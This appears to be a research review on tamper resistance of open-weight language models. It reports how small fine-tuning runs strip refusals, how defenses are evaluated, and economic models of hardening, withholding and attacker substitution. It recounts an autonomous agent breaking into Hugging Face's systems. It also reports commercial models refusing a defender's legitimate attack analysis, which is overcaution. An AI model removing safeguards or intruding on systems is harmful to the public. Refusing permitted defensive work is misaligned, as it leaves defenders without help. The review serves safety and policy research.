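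Fine-tuning on very little data can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples left the standard Llama 3 chat model answering 75.4% of harmful requests. Two versions with the paper's own safety training had answered none before, and answered 59.6% and 85.7% afterwards. The same training did much less damage to other skills the models had recently acquired, such as answering science questions, so refusals seem unusually fragile rather than just one of many things a model forgets.

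Other experiments found far less damage. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the full Dolly data, its average harmfulness rose from 1.18 to 1.61 on the five-point scale. Training on a random hundred of the examples raised it only to 1.21. The full training also lowered the quality of the follower's model, whose conversation score dropped from 5.40 to 3.36 out of 10. These studies used different models, training settings and measures, so nobody can yet give a general rate of accidental damage. A developer would have to measure it for its own model, with the kinds of data its users are likely to have.

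A defense that fails against adversarial followers may still help when followers mean no harm. In TamperBench, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. With CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, the average was 0.26, although CRL made no difference to the average under malicious attacks. Qi and colleagues consider protecting against accidents a worthwhile goal, as long as the designers say plainly that the defense covers only accidents.

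### What a fair test measures

Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against the follower's effort, both for the defended model and for an undefended model under the same attack. A result such as "resists 500 steps" gives a developer only one point on that curve. They also borrow a check from earlier research on attacks that alter a model's inputs. If doubling the number of attack steps raises the success rate, the first attack was too weak to show that the defense works. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

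Training steps are often not the best measure of a follower's effort. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured effort in training data. They filtered medical text out of a small model's training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Matching an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers then took a follower more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. A ratio like this is more useful to a developer than a pass or a fail, especially where good data is expensive, but it holds only for the training settings that the testers tried.

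The follower in a test must therefore be free to adapt to the defense. Qi and colleagues advise testers to use several seeds and well-established training software, and to report the worst case. Even five seeds are few, because an attack that succeeds one time in five will fail in all five runs about a third of the time. If the designers can't test the full range of attacks, they can narrow the claim. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would state the follower's methods, data and budget.

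Finally, a test has to measure harm and ability in the same model at the same time. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine the two in one number. Their safety score is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and their capability score is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at regular intervals and add up the results over the whole attack:

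$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \cdot \text{capability}(t)\, dt$$

This is the tamper resistance integral. The published values are all below 1, so they correspond to averages over the 500 steps of the attack. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and both fall from a safety of 0.7 to 0.4. If the first falls after 400 steps and the second after 50, the first scores 0.38 and the second 0.26. A test run only at the end of the attack would rate them equally.

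Among eleven models, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defense, scored highest with 0.358. An undefended Llama 3.1 got 0.316, and a Llama 3 model trained to withstand disturbances of its activations got 0.321. The difference between the two Llama models is too small to mean anything, since changing only the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. TAR came last, at about 0.15. Its model got only about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

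The integral suits a developer who wants a model to remain both safe and useful, but it measures deterrence poorly. In TAR's original tests, the undefended Llama model answered 70.5% of biosecurity questions and 67.3% of other questions correctly, so it would score 0.295 × 0.673, or about 0.20. A model that harmful training had reduced to guessing would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The ruined model scores slightly lower, although an attacker would want only the dangerous one.

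To judge deterrence, testers could instead record the least effort with which any follower obtains a model that is both harmful enough and capable enough for its purpose:

$$E^* = \min_a \{\, \text{effort}(a) : \text{harm}(a) \ge h,\ \text{ability}(a) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Here $a$ ranges over all the attacks tried, including those without training, and failed attempts count towards the effort. Sakamoto and colleagues' measure of locking is similar, with effort measured in hours of computing. A test can only give an upper limit on $E^*$, because a follower may find an attack that takes less effort than any the testers tried.

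## Outcomes when followers differ, bear costs and can choose another model

Tests of tamper resistance measure how much effort it takes to misuse one model, but followers can usually choose among several. An attacker can take whichever is easiest to misuse, and a company building a product whichever is easiest to adapt. How much a developer gains by hardening or withholding a model therefore depends on what else people can download.

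### Followers who share the revenue

Economists who model fine-tuning mostly leave out attackers and study companies that adapt a model in order to sell it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, call the developer a generalist and the adapting company a specialist. The two first agree that the developer will get a share $\delta$ of the revenue. The developer then brings the model to performance $\alpha_0$, and the specialist improves it to $\alpha_1$. If revenue equals $\alpha_1$ and costs grow with the square of each side's contribution, the payoffs are

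$$U_G = \delta\alpha_1 - c_0\alpha_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\alpha_1 - c_1(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2$$

The specialist moves last, so we solve for its best response first. It improves the model until another unit of performance would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, $1-\delta$. The size of this improvement doesn't depend on $\alpha_0$, so the developer weighs its own costs in the same way, and the equilibrium is

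$$\alpha_0 = \frac{\delta}{2c_0}, \qquad \alpha_1 = \frac{\delta}{2c_0} + \frac{1-\delta}{2c_1}$$

Suppose $c_0 = 1$ and $c_1 = 0.5$, so that the specialist can improve the model at half the developer's cost. A developer that keeps all the revenue gets no help from the specialist, reaches a performance of 0.5 and earns 0.25. If it gives the specialist a third of the revenue, performance rises to 0.67 and the developer earns 0.33, so it would share revenue even if it could dictate the terms. Laufer and colleagues prove that if each side's payoff has a single peak as $\delta$ varies, the efficient agreements lie between the two peaks, provided both sides do better there than without a deal.

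When there are many specialists, each falls into one of three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't use it. For example, a specialist that keeps half the revenue from a model that would bring in 10 without improvement enters the market if launching the product costs 3. The first unit of improvement earns it 0.5, so it contributes if that unit costs 0.4 and free-rides if it costs 0.6. If the launch costs 8, the unimproved model would lose money, so the specialist abstains unless improvements can make up the loss. Laufer and colleagues prove that every specialist whose payoff has a single peak falls into one of these groups.

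A developer that hardens its model changes these calculations. If benign fine-tuning becomes slower, some contributors become free-riders, and if the model's general quality drops, some free-riders become abstainers. Abstainers get a payoff of zero in the basic game, but a specialist that can adapt another open model gets more than that by leaving, so it will leave sooner.

### Rules on openness and safety

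A developer of open weights usually can't collect a share of what others earn with them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the developer choose a level of openness $\omega$ between 0 (closed) and 1 (everything public, without restrictions). As openness rises, the developer gives up its share $\delta$ of the revenue for a gain in reputation worth a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but has to pay to run it.

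A regulator then sets a threshold $\theta$ and a penalty $p$ for models below it. The penalty stands for the burden of rules from which open models are exempt, such as some documentation duties in the EU AI Act. Qiu and colleagues derive the penalty at which the developer is indifferent between staying closed and meeting the threshold:

$$p = \theta\,\big[(\delta - \epsilon - c)\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_0\big]$$

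Here $c$ is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. With $\delta = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $c = 0.01$ and a performance of 1 before and after fine-tuning, a threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of about 0.70. For a model with a tenth of that performance, a penalty of 0.07 is enough. A penalty large enough for the developer of a weak model to open it may therefore be too small for the developer of a strong model to do the same.

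If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the developer pays it and stays closed, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws the model altogether. In the computed examples, well-chosen rules made both companies better off when the original model was weak, because the specialist could then improve it a lot. When the original model was strong, the rules only moved profit from the developer to the specialist. The indifference curve is proved for these particular cost functions, whereas the gains and losses were calculated for chosen parameter values. Qiu and colleagues leave out misuse, so their analysis can't determine how open a dangerous model should be.

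Competition also affects openness. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the adapting company can move to a rival developer in a second period. A developer that is certain to lose this customer opens its model as far as possible and charges the higher of two possible prices before the customer leaves.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply the fine-tuning game to safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, the developer and the specialist share it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each earns 0.75. If a regulator requires specialists to reach 0.9, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist will meet the requirement anyway. Safety then drops from 1 to 0.9. The developer's profit rises to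 0.9, while the specialist's falls to 0.09, which is still enough for it to take part.

Rules for both companies can prevent this. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the specialist 1.2, each adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. Both earn more than they would without regulation, because each profits from the other's investment and neither would have invested this much on its own. However, such rules work only on followers who obey them.

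### Defenders and attackers with the same model

Some followers use a model against each other. In Landolt and colleagues' game about software flaws, an adversary gains exactly what a defender loses. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then about 11% of users install it each week. The adversary only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, although it can also learn from a patch once the defender ships it. The probability that a step succeeds in a given week depends on which model the player has.

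The AI lab that leads the game can release its model to everyone, give it to the defender some weeks before everyone else, or withhold it from both sides. The estimated success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview show why an early start helps the defender. The table gives the average number of weeks each side needs for one flaw if it works without interruption and the adversary doesn't wait for a patch.

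| Who has the newer model | Defender ships a patch | Adversary has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Only the defender | 10.2 | 11.7 |

The newer model saves the adversary more time than the defender, so giving it to both widens the adversary's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it to the defender alone puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues found that with two flaws to fix, the lab did best by giving the defender a 24-week head start, which lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under an immediate public release. When they varied the estimated success rates, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

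The choice of 24 weeks is less well supported. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a lab, so they picked a cost at which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. Backward induction guarantees that the contest between defender and adversary has a unique value, but the length of the head start is a numerical result. They also assume that the adversary can't get a comparable model from anyone else in the meantime.

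### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easily available, and a large, scattered population of defenders. If the developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders search for substitutes and find them after random times, at rates $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_D$ per year. Each group chooses its search effort independently, so the search has a unique equilibrium.

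By time $t$, a group has found a substitute with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, so a release helps only the remaining share, $e^{-\lambda t}$. With Commey's illustrative annual rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year, and a release would give access to the other 39% and 50%. It would also reach nearly all opportunistic attackers, who rarely find substitutes. Whether release is better overall depends on how much harm or protection each group produces with the model.

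A head start for selected defenders works only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate $\mu$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the probability of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

With Commey's baseline of $\mu = 2.5$, a year's head start succeeds 70% of the time, and the 24 weeks from Landolt and colleagues' calculation would succeed 58%. If defenders are slow ($\mu = 0.5$) and adversaries fast ($\lambda_S = 4$), a year's head start succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer one is barely better.

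Commey compared four policies: permanently controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no restrictions. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes. Release with safeguards did best when misuse was moderate, especially if adversaries were fast. The head start was often best at higher levels of misuse, and release with almost no restrictions was best only when there was very little misuse to prevent.

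Release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and unrestricted release in 6.8%, though these shares aren't probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, and with narrower ranges it fell to 7.7%. The formulas for access and head starts are theorems about the stylized model, but the ranking of policies depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

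One such input is how well removable safeguards deter opportunistic attackers. Commey's baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of misuse by these attackers. That figure may be too high for popular models, because casual attackers can download versions without safeguards. In 10a Labs' sample of applications built on such models, 43% referred to a registry that lets users install a model with one command.

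Defenders sometimes need open weights as well. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to Commey, Hugging Face's response team first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, which refused requests that contained real attack material. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. The case shows that restrictions can hinder a legitimate defender, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

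### The case against restricting open weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights would not stop people from removing safeguards, because customers can also remove those of closed models through fine-tuning services, as the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. A ban could also push users towards channels that are harder to monitor. As signs of this displacement, Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Many countries also lack the hardware to train advanced models, so they need open weights to run and adapt their own.

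The point about fine-tuning services is correct, but providers of closed models keep controls that publishers of open weights lack. The evidence that attackers would switch models is also indirect. Chip smuggling and office workers' use of forbidden chatbots show that people evade restrictions, but not how many attackers would find another model if a developer withheld its own. Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into the chips that run models, but concedes that these are not yet available for most hardware.

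### When hardening sends the attacker to a rival

The earlier payoff example had only one model. Suppose now that a rival has published an equally capable one, and that misusing the rival's model reduces the attacker's payoff by 5. Before that reduction, the attacker still gains 10 from a successful attack, which causes harm of 20 whichever model is used. Suppose also that the value of 10 from a release includes the benefit to harmless users, and that hardening reduces their benefit by 3 because the model becomes harder to adapt. The developer bears this loss through lower demand. The last column shows the developer's payoff minus the harm from the rival's model, and leaves out the attacker's gain.

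| Developer's move | Attacker's profit from this model | Attacker's profit from the rival | Developer's payoff | Total for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | none | 5 | 0 | −20 |
| Release the plain model | 8 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Release the hardened model | −2 | 5 | 7 | −13 |

Hardening improves the developer's payoff by 17, but the attack still happens. The harm to the world is still 20, as with the plain model, and benign users are 3 worse off. Releasing the plain model now gives the best combined payoff for everyone except the attacker, but the developer still prefers to release the hardened one. Withholding gives the worst total because it gives up the model's benefits without preventing the attack.

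Economists have studied the same problem in theft. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, shows that people acting alone may take precautions partly to divert thieves to others, while ignoring how much their precautions discourage theft in general. The effect on other owners depends partly on whether thieves can see the protection. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars, was in use. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so owners without the device benefited too. In parts of Mexico, Ford installed Lojack in a publicly known set of models. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of those models fell but other owners faced a higher risk. Anyone can test published weights before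 choosing which model to attack, so a hardened open model is more like the Fords in Mexico than a car with a hidden device.

The outcome changes if rivals also harden their models. Suppose the rival has the same payoffs as the developer, and hardening raises the cost of attacking its model from 5 to 12. Once the developer has hardened, the attacker would turn to an unprotected rival, so the rival gets −10 if it does nothing and 7 if it hardens. It hardens, the attacker stays away from both, and no harm occurs. This is what *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) calls a Nash-Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker responds as well as it can to all the defenses and no defender gains by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. When one does exist in the basic game of *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), every defender protects its target with certainty.

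This happy result depends on the rival suffering when someone misuses its model. A rival that ignores the harm gets 10 from a plain release and 7 from a hardened one, so it never hardens. Models that are already public cause a similar problem, since nobody can harden the copies people have downloaded. If $v_j$ is what model $j$ is worth to the attacker and $c_j$ is what it costs to misuse, deterrence requires

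$$c_j \ge v_j \quad \text{for every available model } j$$

A single capable model that is easy to misuse is enough to break this condition.

Hardening does more good if the rival's model is weaker. Suppose that model is worth $v$ to the attacker instead of 10, and misusing it causes harm of $2v$. If $v$ is below 5, misusing it isn't worth the cost of 5, so hardening the developer's model prevents the attack completely. If $v$ is 7, the attacker switches to the rival's model and harm falls from 20 to 14. Hardening then reduces harm by 6, while benign users lose 3. Above $v = 8.5$, benign users lose more than the reduction in harm.

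Much of this protection is temporary because open models keep improving. Commey cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. A developer that hardens or withholds a leading model may prevent some attacks until a rival catches up, but after that attackers may switch to the rival's model.

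### Four kinds of equilibrium

Depending on the costs and the alternatives, a release game can end in any of the following outcomes.

| Outcome | What it requires | Theoretical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by cost | Misuse costs more than it is worth for every available model | Follows directly from the attacker's best response |
| Diversion to a substitute | Hardening makes another model the attacker's most profitable choice | Follows directly from the attacker's best response |
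| Hardening that drives away benign followers | Hardening costs them more than the model's advantage over the next best | Laufer and colleagues' theorem on contributors, free-riders and abstainers, with a better alternative added |
| Withholding | The developer expects less from any release than from keeping the model closed | Qiu and colleagues' theorem on penalties covers the commercial side only |

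There is some evidence that followers respond to how much effort is required. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new models without safeguards per month before a tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. Making the work easier therefore seems to bring in more followers, which suggests that making it harder would keep some out. But attackers still need very few resources to overcome the best resistance that independent tests have confirmed. Added difficulty could plausibly deter casual users, though there is little evidence that it would deter determined ones.

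The evidence for substitution is stronger. Among models whose safeguards people removed, the share that were Chinese rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the change to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. One family of modified models powers 30% of the applications in the sample, mainly because it is easy to install. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Followers evidently choose models that are available and easy to use. None of these figures is direct evidence that attackers left a model because its developer had hardened it.

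Benign followers could leave even if hardening makes the model only slightly less valuable to them. In the example, if they value the plain model at 2 more than the rival's, they switch when hardening lowers its value to them by 3. The developer then loses the 10 it hoped to gain, and a hardened release is worth about as much to it as no release. Real defenses can make a model less useful. TAR, for example, lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects. According to Commey, Meta's case for its open-weight Llama models also rests largely on customers' wish to customize them. But no study here has observed companies abandoning a model because its safeguards made it hard to fine-tune.

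Withholding weights is common, but the motive is often unclear. Qiu and colleagues predict from their model that developers will keep their strongest models closed simply to earn more, and this fits the pattern they observe. Commey points out that private incentives can also lead to too much openness, for example when a company releases a model to undercut a competitor's product and misuse harms other people. Özcan and colleagues note that when one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous, another developer can still freely publish a similar one. Withholding then gains time, and its value depends on how quickly defenders turn early access into working protection. Nobody has yet measured this across the many organizations that would need the protection.
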